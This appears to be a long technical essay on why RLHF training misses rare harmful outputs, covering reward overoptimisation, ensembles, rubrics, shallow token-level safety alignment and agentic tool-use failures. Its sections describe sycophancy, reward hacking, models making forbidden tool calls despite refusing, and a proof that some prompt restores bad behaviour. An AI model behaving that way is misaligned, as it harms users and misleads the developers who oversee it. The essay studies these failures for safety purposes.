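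$$p(t) \approx \frac{p(0)}{1 - t/T}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{\eta \Delta\, p(0)},$$

where $\Delta$ is now the bad answer's advantage. The approximation holds while $p$ is small. Halfway to $T$, the assistant gives the falsehood only twice a day. At 90% of $T$ it gives it ten times a day, and at 99% a hundred times. Developers who tested the policy at regular intervals would see almost nothing for most of the run. Growth can be faster if the falsehood resembles more common answers that training also rewards.

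Best-of-n can also fail. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad, and the reward model scores 95% of the bad answers below every good one but the other 5% above everything else. This reward model would score 95% on a benchmark that paired good answers with bad ones, about as high as the leading scores on *RewardBench*.

With two draws, users almost never see bad answers that the reward model scores correctly, but they see an overrated one whenever either draw produces it, which happens about once in 10,000 conversations. Failures therefore fall from 10,000 a day to about 1,000. Each further draw is another chance to produce an overrated answer and adds roughly 500 failures a day. Failures return to about 10,000 a day at 20 draws and reach about 32,000 with best-of-64, three times as many as with plain sampling.

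### Measuring the rise and fall

A measure generally becomes less useful once somebody optimises for it, a pattern called Goodhart's law. Researchers had noticed this in reward models well before they measured it carefully, because tracking true quality throughout training takes many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

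"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard and treated its score as true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold score.

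The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. With $R$ for the gain in gold score, these formulas fitted their results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, but in both, $a$ describes the initial benefit of optimisation and $b$ describes how quickly it fades. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at $d = a/2b$, and the improvement is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the improvement is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

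The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. The formula then correctly predicted the results of a further experiment up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to results the team had already seen.

Larger reward models gave better results. As their size increased, $b$ fell smoothly, while $a$ hardly changed in reinforcement learning. For example, if $a$ is 1 and a larger reward model lowers $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3, and its height rises from 1.8 to 3.1. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score.

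Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started at a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any distance. It only made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

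The number of dangerous answers may already have been rising for a while when average quality peaks, so the peak doesn't show when an assistant is safest. In the example above, going from β = 0.66 to β = 0.5 adds 26 failures in ten million answers, too few to show up in an average, and ordinary answers might still be improving.

### What later experiments added

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with openly available models. Their gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between people. They saw the same rise and fall in the gold model's score.

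In their experiments, a strong enough KL penalty prevented the fall when a single reward model had learned from the noisy labels, but the final policy was significantly worse than it could have been. This fits the view that the penalty works like stopping training early. *Olmo 3* reported no overoptimisation in training without a KL penalty, so a developer can't assume that every training run reaches the peak.

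In both gold-model experiments, another neural network took the place of people. Such a network may share more of the proxies' mistakes than a person would, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are. The experiments also leave out cases where people choose the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

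### Why average error is a poor guide

The reference model gives the falsehood from the first example only once in ten million answers. Even if the reward model scores it 6.6 points too high, that adds only 0.00000066 to the reward model's average error on the reference model's answers. Yet at β = 0.1, the policy gives this falsehood almost every time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derived a formula for which errors matter. They assume that the true quality of the reference model's answers to a prompt is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model's scores have the same spread but may be in the wrong order. If $v(u)$ is the true quality of the answer with score $u$, the ideal policy's average quality is

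$$\frac{\int_0^1 v(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}.$$

The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ grows exponentially with the score, so mistakes among the highest-scoring answers dominate the result. The KL divergence depends only on β, whatever order the scores are in, and therefore gives no warning of these mistakes. At β = 0.1, the formula gives these results for four reward models:

| Mistake in the scores | Correct on random pairs | Average quality after training | Outputs from the worst 1% of answers |
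|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.90 | 0.0005% |
| Order reversed within the worse half | 75% | 0.90 | 0.06% |
| Order reversed within the better half | 75% | 0.60 | 0.0005% |
| Worst 1% and best 1% exchanged | 96% | 0.81 | 9.5% |

The two reward models with a reversed half have the same average error and accuracy, but one produces a much better policy. This supports the paper's advice to focus on the best answers.

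The reward model in the last row gets 96% of random pairs right. Training against it raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.81, but also makes the worst answers nearly ten times as common as before. Developers who checked only accuracy and average quality would probably be pleased with it.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

The size of the largest errors also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. They ask whether a KL penalty can prevent high scores from coming mostly from $X$ rather than $V$.

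The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while the sizes of stock-market gains and losses are heavy-tailed. Here "tail" refers to the size of the errors, not to how often bad outputs occur.

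Heavy-tailed errors make the scores heavy-tailed too, and a policy can then earn an enormous average score at almost no cost. Suppose the average score starts at zero. Choose some high score $t$ and change the policy so that a fraction $c/t$ of its answers score above $t$. These answers alone contribute at least $c$ to the average, and for large $t$ the rest of the distribution hardly changes. The KL divergence is approximately

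$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{P(U > t)}.$$

To raise the average score by about 10, the policy would need a divergence of roughly this size:

| Score $t$ | Answers above $t$ | Heavy tail, $P(U > t) = t^{-3}$ | Light tail, $P(U > t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |

In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can earn a huge average score by giving a few extreme answers and leaving nearly all the others unchanged. The penalty shrinks towards zero as these answers become rarer and more extreme. If true value is light-tailed, such a small change can't raise it much, so users gain little from the huge score. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist, but training may not find them, since other policies also earn very high scores.

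The paper also proves that if value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. Gao and colleagues give a formula for normal distributions. When true value has mean zero and the error is equally variable, an answer that scores 4 has an average true value of 2. High scores therefore overstate true value, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

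### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were approximately normally distributed, while the shape of Starling's distribution was ambiguous. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked light-tailed.

Ordinary sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so an attack algorithm was used to search for strings that the Starling reward model would score highly. The highest-scoring string it found scored only 2.24 and had a probability of about $e^{-1340}$ under the Llama model. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the Llama model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A policy could raise the average score far more by choosing among normal answers.

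These results suggest that a KL penalty won't fail in this extreme way with reward models like these. But the researchers measured the distribution of scores, not errors, because they had no true values to compare the scores with. A sample of 16,000 texts would also have only about a 0.2% chance of including an answer that occurs once in ten million. And an overrated answer can spread without an enormous score, as in the first example, where an advantage of 2 was enough.

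The assumption that errors are independent of value is more doubtful. If errors were independent and light-tailed, the gold score in Gao's experiments shouldn't have fallen. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be worse. Gao and colleagues attribute this to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

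Selecting answers by score can fail even if the reward model's errors average zero at every level of true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers more than one standard deviation from average correctly, but adds a normal error with variance 4 to the others. About one answer in a billion deserves a score above 6, while about one in 800 is a mediocre answer that gets such a score through error. However high developers set the minimum score, they mostly select mediocre answers whose errors raised their scores. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of the selected answers tends to zero as the minimum rises, but their distributions imply a limit of 1 instead. If the same error applied to every answer, the average would rise without limit.

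Developers could rule out infinite scores by capping them. This helps if the extreme scores are mistakes, but it hides real differences if some answers are far better or worse than the rest. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

### The flattery update of April 2025

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows how a combination of rewards can overrate an answer even if one of them scores it correctly. According to OpenAI, the primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and the update's changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, weakened that signal's influence.

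Suppose the primary reward model scores a flattering answer 2 points below a frank one, and the user-rating reward model scores it 3 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 1 point lower overall. With equal weights, it scores half a point higher. At β = 0.5, changing only the weights in this way makes the odds of the flattering answer about 20 times higher.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the update generally did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

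The user trial wasn't an independent check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had just started to reward. A policy trained to earn those ratings would probably score well whether or not its answers had improved.

None of the evaluations that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The behaviour was noticeable within days, so a modest test for it would probably have found it. OpenAI said it would add such a test and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release. Its explanation of the cause is tentative, since OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

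### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to use too many metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Under the formula for the ideal policy, a score advantage only slightly larger than β would produce that increase.

The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained it with a separate reward for a playful, nerdy style. The company later compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, that reward tended to be higher for the answers with those words.

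OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures grew by almost the same proportion in conversations without them. The company found many more such mentions in the examples that GPT-5.5 learned to imitate. It explained that reusing models' answers as training data can reinforce such habits, which means that an overrated phrase can stay common even after the reward is removed.

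OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed its reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress the habit. OpenAI doesn't say whether that reward came from human comparisons, but the case shows how any reward can spread a feature its designers didn't mean to encourage.

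Comparing answers with and without a feature would also work for more serious problems, but only if people know which feature to look for, and a wrong dose is harder to notice than a mention of a goblin.

### Combining several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, developers can combine them so that a bad output needs more than one model's high score to be rated highly. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They tried using the average of the five scores, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

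In best-of-n experiments with up to 12,500 samples, taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models or penalising disagreement among them prevented overoptimisation. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy, because one very high score can still dominate the average. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

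In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall in quality but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the final quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which significantly lowered the final quality. The ensembles also helped when the reward models were about as large as the policy.

An ensemble of reward models can't correct a mistake that all its members share. Suppose one model scores a falsehood 2 points above good answers and another scores it 3 points below. Training on the lowest score then makes the falsehood less common. But if all five models in an ensemble score it 1.8 to 2.2 points above good answers, training on the lowest score still multiplies its odds by about 37 at β = 0.5. Shared mistakes seem likely when all the models start from the same network and learn from the same labellers.

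Duan and colleagues argue that running several large reward models takes too much compute, and propose a different design for a single one. Their model builds each score from non-negative factors and pushes most of them towards zero, which should leave a few meaningful ones. In a test where the worse answers were longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

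Two experts compared answers to 50 prompts from the original model and from a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the new reward model. On average, they preferred the trained policy's answers 51% of the time and the original model's 31%. This shows that the training improved the answers, but not that the policy was better than one trained with an ordinary reward model. Benchmark results were mixed. In one of the two trained policies, instruction following rose from 44.9% to 52.4%, while accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages fell from 72.5% to 60.7%.

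### Fresh comparisons on the current policy's answers

Training makes overrated answers more common, which gives developers a chance to find them. If they collect 100,000 new comparisons from the current policy, the number that include the falsehood depends on how far it has spread:

| Policy that supplied the answers | Expected examples of the falsehood |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 |
| Trained at β = 0.5 | 1 |
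| Trained at β = 0.25 | 60 |

A reward model could learn to give a falsehood a lower score from 60 examples of it, but probably not from one. New preference comparisons therefore work best on mistakes that have already become common, and are much less useful against overrated answers that are still rare.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of fresh comparisons from their fitted curve. If developers split training into $k$ equal rounds and build a new reward model before each one, the final gold score increases by

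$$b\, d \log k.$$

Four rounds would add about $1.4\,bd$. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. The researchers didn't test these assumptions and expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short. In Anthropic's 2022 project, such fresh comparisons covered only helpfulness.

New comparisons also won't help if labellers can't detect the falsehood, because they will choose it again for its confident style.

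### Rubrics for the best answers

To make a reward model's highest scores more accurate, developers need examples of very good answers, which their own policy rarely produces. Stronger models can supply these answers, but a reward model trained on them may learn to recognise the stronger model's style. Zhang and colleagues instead used the answers to write rubrics, since a list of explicit criteria can leave style out.

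For each prompt, GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric without seeing any answers. It then compared the two highest-scoring answers from a pool and revised the rubric to reflect their differences. It repeated this several times, comparing better answers as it went. Two excellent answers scored the same on one medical rubric until the revision added a requirement to mention urgent imaging.

The researchers used the rubrics to train a policy with 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. These are the percentages of comparisons that the trained policy won:

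| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Revised with one pair from a stronger model | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Revised with four pairs from several strong models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so these gains may partly reflect its biases. Scores also rose on separate health and finance tests that use criteria written by experts. In longer training runs, the policies trained on the simpler rubrics improved and then declined quickly. The best rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

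The rubrics still ranked strong answers poorly. On pairs from the stronger model, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3% and the best revised ones on 49.2%, with ties counted as errors. On pairs from the weaker starting model, agreement rose from 66.2% to at most 69.8%.

This method aims to improve good answers, which isn't quite the same as preventing harmful ones. When Zhang and colleagues examined the revisions to the health rubrics, they found that penalties and prohibitions came somewhat more often from comparing the weaker model's answers than from comparing the stronger model's. Two excellent answers to a medical question are both unlikely to recommend a lethal dose, so comparing them is unlikely to produce a rule against it. For the assistant, the developers would also need to add fluent but dangerous answers to the pool so that the revised rubric includes a reason to reject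 them.

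## Prompts and tasks that the comparisons did not cover

Training lowers the failure rate on the prompts it uses. The policy's behaviour on other prompts depends on how well the policy and the reward model generalise. The formula for the ideal policy applies to each prompt separately, but training computes neither a score nor a KL penalty for a prompt it never uses, so it does not directly train the policy to give good answers to that prompt or keep it close to the reference model there.

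### Most failures from a small share of traffic

Suppose training has made the assistant very safe on 99.9% of its traffic but missed the other 0.1%, which might be requests to operate unfamiliar software:

| Prompts | Conversations a day | Failure rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by training | 9,990,000 | one in 10 million | 1 |
| Not covered | 10,000 | one in 1,000 | 10 |

Prompts that the comparisons did not cover produce about 90% of the failures. Halving the failure rate on these prompts would prevent five failures a day, while cutting it to a tenth on the covered prompts would prevent less than one.

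Collecting more comparisons from ordinary traffic would hardly help. Out of 100,000, only about 100 would involve the kinds of prompts that earlier comparisons missed, and those 100 would probably include no bad answer. The developers could set aside 10,000 comparisons for these prompts only if they knew which prompts had been missed.

Theory gives some reason to expect generalisation. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples. The proof assumes "feature coverage", which roughly means that the examples vary in all the ways that matter to the score. Training examples that leave out a kind of task could violate that assumption.

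The guarantee is also too weak to rule out rare failures. If each failure lowers the reward by one point, a one-in-a-million failure lowers the average reward by 0.000001. Even if the constant in the formula is 1, guaranteeing a shortfall no larger than that would take a trillion examples.

### Changes confined to the first few tokens

Gaps in coverage can also occur partway through an answer. If a model nearly always refused a request during training, it was rarely trained on answers that begin to comply with that request.

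Leaving aside answers that start with a refusal and then turn harmful, the probability of a harmful answer is

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{no refusal at the start}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no refusal at the start}).$$

Suppose training reduces the first factor to one in a million and leaves the second at 70%. The assistant looks extremely safe, but if an unfamiliar prompt raises the first factor to one in ten, 7% of answers are harmful. If training had also reduced the second factor to 1%, only one in a thousand answers to the same prompt would be harmful.

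Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changed how models begin their answers. Before safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers made its answers begin with one of five stock refusals, such as "I cannot", the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal. Gemma-7B's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A model can therefore look fairly safe even if training has taught it little more than how to begin a refusal.

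Qi and colleagues then compared the safety-trained models with the originals, token by token, on harmful answers. The models' next-token probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later. When an answer already began harmfully, the chance that a safety-trained model would continue harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%.

The researchers blame the training data. People don't naturally write example answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a policy that has learned to open with a refusal rarely samples any other opening, so training almost never penalizes what it would write after a different one. The same shortage of samples slows training on rare bad answers.

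Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation that applies to supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A language model tends to continue an answer the way it began, so even an untrained model can finish a refusal that somebody has started. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a token's logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.95, the first gets 19 times the push.

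Their theorem assumes that later tokens become nearly certain. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but the researchers describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At 0.5, training's push on a token is still half its maximum, so the theorem explains why training affects early tokens more but not why it would leave later ones unchanged. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that RLHF is also concentrated on early tokens.

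By 2026, researchers were treating the finding as established and trying to fix the problem. Qi and colleagues had already shown that training on answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal often made models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used preference training in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens averaged 9.0 across three models with staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard DPO.

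Two other methods have the model reason about safety before it answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that its training changed the model most around an explicit decision about the request, rather than in the opening words. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) found a large, sustained change throughout answers to safety prompts and little change on general ones. Changing later tokens doesn't by itself make them safe, but these measurements suggest that the concentration of change in the opening words comes from how developers train models and can be avoided.

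### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

Many assistants now act as agents, which means they can call tools to search a database or transfer money as well as write text. Comparisons between chat answers may not teach such a model which actions to take, even if they teach it what to write.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. They reported that preference training on chat-like prompts restored good behaviour in chat, but that the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

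Several studies from 2026 measure the split in released models. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models the same harmful requests in plain chat and with tools available. Fixed rules identified unsafe tool calls, for example a call that skipped a required authorisation. Here are the percentages of requests refused in chat, and of those refused requests that led to an unsafe call once the model had tools:

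| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, neutral instructions | Unsafe call, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 63 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 37 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 25 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 25 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 8 | 4 |

Refusals in chat therefore did not reliably predict what most of these models did with tools. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, so false alarms could explain much of the lowest figures but not the high ones. Command R's rate was low only because it rarely called a tool. It did so for 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

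The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these changes in eight open models. On average, the models refused 92% of harmful requests in conversation, 94% when instructed to behave as an agent without any tools, 69% when given tools but asked to answer in words, and 53% when given tools and told to act. The total drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

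A language model judged the answers given without tools, while a program checked for specific tool calls in the other conditions, so part of the drop from 94% to 69% may come from the change in scoring method. That change doesn't affect the further drop to 53%, because the program scored both conditions.

When tools were present, the researchers could still detect from the models' internal activity that a request was harmful. But the models needed a stronger signal of harm to refuse than they did without tools. This suggests that the models represented the harm but had not learned to act on it when they had tools.

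Frontier models have the same problem. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of them in settings such as finance, education and law, using mostly adversarial requests. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, and the other five in 21% to 33%. Much of Claude's advantage came from calling no tools. Among runs with at least one tool call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

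Some models refused in their text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of its 266 refusals. A reward model that scored only the final message could have rated many of those runs as safe.

These failures were also more common in some subjects than in others. Under neutral instructions, the six models avoided forbidden calls in an average of 56% of employment runs but only 20% of education runs. A developer who tested only employment tasks would greatly underestimate how often the models fail.

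The gap is sometimes smaller. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that tools raised the rate of failed refusals by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

None of these tests of released models can show that missing comparisons caused the gap, because the researchers didn't control the training. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) comes closer by training models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the data. For three combinations of model and training recipe, the refusals carried over to decisions about tools, and the models still made at least 94.9% of harmless calls. Results for other models were inconclusive, and the researchers ran each training only once. Training on chat can evidently generalise to tools, but a developer can't count on it.

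### Collecting comparisons for long tasks

The direct remedy is to collect comparisons on agentic tasks. The labeller then compares two trajectories instead of two answers. A trajectory is the complete record of the model's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a benchmark of such comparisons. About 70% of the trajectories came from running each task several times with different models and settings, which produced a natural mixture of good and bad attempts. The team made the rest by introducing mistakes, such as an agent that ignores a changed budget or keeps repeating a failed call.

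Three language models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the team took the median. If the scores differed by two points or more, another model reviewed the case, and the team discarded cases that remained unclear. The team then paired a high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one from the same task and asked a model to compare them directly. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if this comparison agreed with the scores.

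People checked 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance so that 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.71 on complex planning to 0.86 on safety. If each answer was equally likely to be the better one, two people agreed on about 86% to 93% of pairs. This is well above the 63% to 77% in the early chat datasets, but the team had already removed the unclear cases.

When rating safety, the team judged each trajectory by its worst step. An agent that made progress on a harmful task before refusing got a poor label, even if its final message was faultless. This rule helps keep a good ending from hiding a dangerous step, but the label given to the reward model still doesn't identify which step was dangerous.

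Suppose a trajectory has $T$ actions and its score is the sum of a score for each:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T.$$

A comparison depends only on the total score of each trajectory, so adding 5 to the score of one action and subtracting 5 from another in the same trajectory doesn't affect it. With 200 actions in each trajectory, the reward model has to learn 400 scores from one choice. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about clips of navigation tasks, and collects labels for the reasons behind each choice as well as the choice. For the assistant, a labeller could mark the action that deleted somebody's files, which would be far more informative than a preference for the other trajectory.

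A task with more actions also has more chances to fail. In the earlier example, the uncovered prompts led to a failure once in a thousand conversations. If each conversation involved 200 actions, a failure rate of one in 200,000 per action would be enough to produce that result. Comparisons that include a few dozen such trajectories would almost certainly contain no failures.

Developers can also struggle to find good trajectories. For *TRIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long travel-planning tasks, researchers generated about 120,000 trajectories, of which only about 500 were fully correct. Three rounds of feedback on the model's errors raised the number that passed to about 9,000, and the researchers kept about 3,000 after stricter checks. Without this kind of repair, most comparisons would be between two failed trajectories.

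Some developers use rubrics or step-by-step rewards instead of comparisons for these tasks. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes rescoring existing tool-using trajectories with rubrics before reinforcement learning. But models trained with more detailed rewards still need varied tasks. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned travel planning well from frequent rewards, but its average accuracy on seven sets of knowledge questions fell from 41.9% to 36.7%.

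Reward models need testing on long tasks. Wang, Hu and colleagues report that every type of judge they tried became much less accurate on longer trajectories. Their trajectories had 2 to 64 turns, with a median of nine, so the results give little evidence of how accurate judges would be on tasks with hundreds of actions.

### Whether some prompt always brings the behaviour back

Developers could keep adding prompts and tasks until they had covered everything they could think of. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt that brings back a bad behaviour would still exist. Their argument has four premises:

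1. Every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour.
2. The language model is a mixture of a bad component and a good one. The bad component has a weight $\alpha$, which may be tiny but isn't zero.
3. The bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$.
4. The two components stay distinguishable. In text from the bad component, each new sentence raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of that component by more than $\beta$ on average.

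The proof uses Bayes' rule. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the model is following its bad component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)},$$

where $P_-(s)$ and $P_+(s)$ are the probabilities that the bad and good components give to the prompt. By the fourth premise, there are prompts that multiply the odds by at least $e^\beta$ per sentence. A small starting weight therefore only delays the result. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some prompt brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and its length in sentences need be no more than about

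$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

With $\alpha$ at one in a million, $\beta = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives four sentences. If training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the result is five. Showing the best of 16 answers adds about half a sentence, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer (a lower $\alpha$) but easier to distinguish (a higher $\beta$). They estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as large in a chat model trained with RLHF as in a model without it. Suppose training reduces $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million while raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5. The assistant would then behave badly a thousand times less often in ordinary use, but the guaranteed length would fall from 11 sentences to four.

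Without the theorem's third and fourth premises, a positive probability does not guarantee that a behaviour can be made likely. For example, a model might give a harmful answer one time in a million, whatever the conversation contains, so no prompt could change that probability.

Wolf and colleagues note that anyone can write a language model as a mixture, for example by grouping the sources of its training text. But this doesn't guarantee that any component stays bad after every prompt. Qi and colleagues trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful start, which works directly against the premise that such a component exists. Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge that the components may become harder to distinguish as the text grows, in which case the required length would follow a different formula.

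Their experiments gave the theory some support, as a Llama 2 chat model began to behave badly after about three sentences, roughly the number the theory predicted. However, nobody knows how to extract the components from a real model, so the researchers used a separately trained model to represent the bad component. They tested traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which may behave differently from giving instructions for a crime.

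The theorem also covers only the next sentence from a model with fixed weights and no other safeguards. One bad sentence isn't necessarily a useful set of instructions, and a separate filter could block the answer. Limiting prompt length could also help, but not much if four sentences are enough.

Finally, the theorem guarantees that a prompt exists, but not that anyone will send it. A prompt that nobody sends doesn't add to the assistant's failure rate, even if it would always cause harm. If people looking for prompts that always cause harm found one and used it in ten conversations a day, they would nearly double the 11 daily failures in the earlier example.

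## What an ordinary test can show about rare failures

Developers usually judge a trained policy by its average reward and by a test of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. The invented assistant's developers cannot determine from either measure whether it fails 10,000 times a day or 10.

### Two policies with the same average reward

Suppose that policy A gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand conversations. As in the bleach example, its dangerous answers score −3.4 and its acceptable ones score 1.2, so its average reward is

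$$0.999 \times 1.2 + 0.001 \times (-3.4) = 1.1954.$$

Policy B gives a dangerous answer only once in a million conversations, but its acceptable answers are very slightly worse and score 1.1954046. Its average reward is

$$0.999999 \times 1.1954046 + 0.000001 \times (-3.4) = 1.1954.$$

Policy A fails 10,000 times a day and policy B fails ten times, but their average rewards are equal, so no number of test prompts would separate them by that measure. Reading their acceptable answers wouldn't help either. The reward for A's acceptable answers is only 0.0046 higher than for B's, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that people would prefer A's 50.1% of the time.

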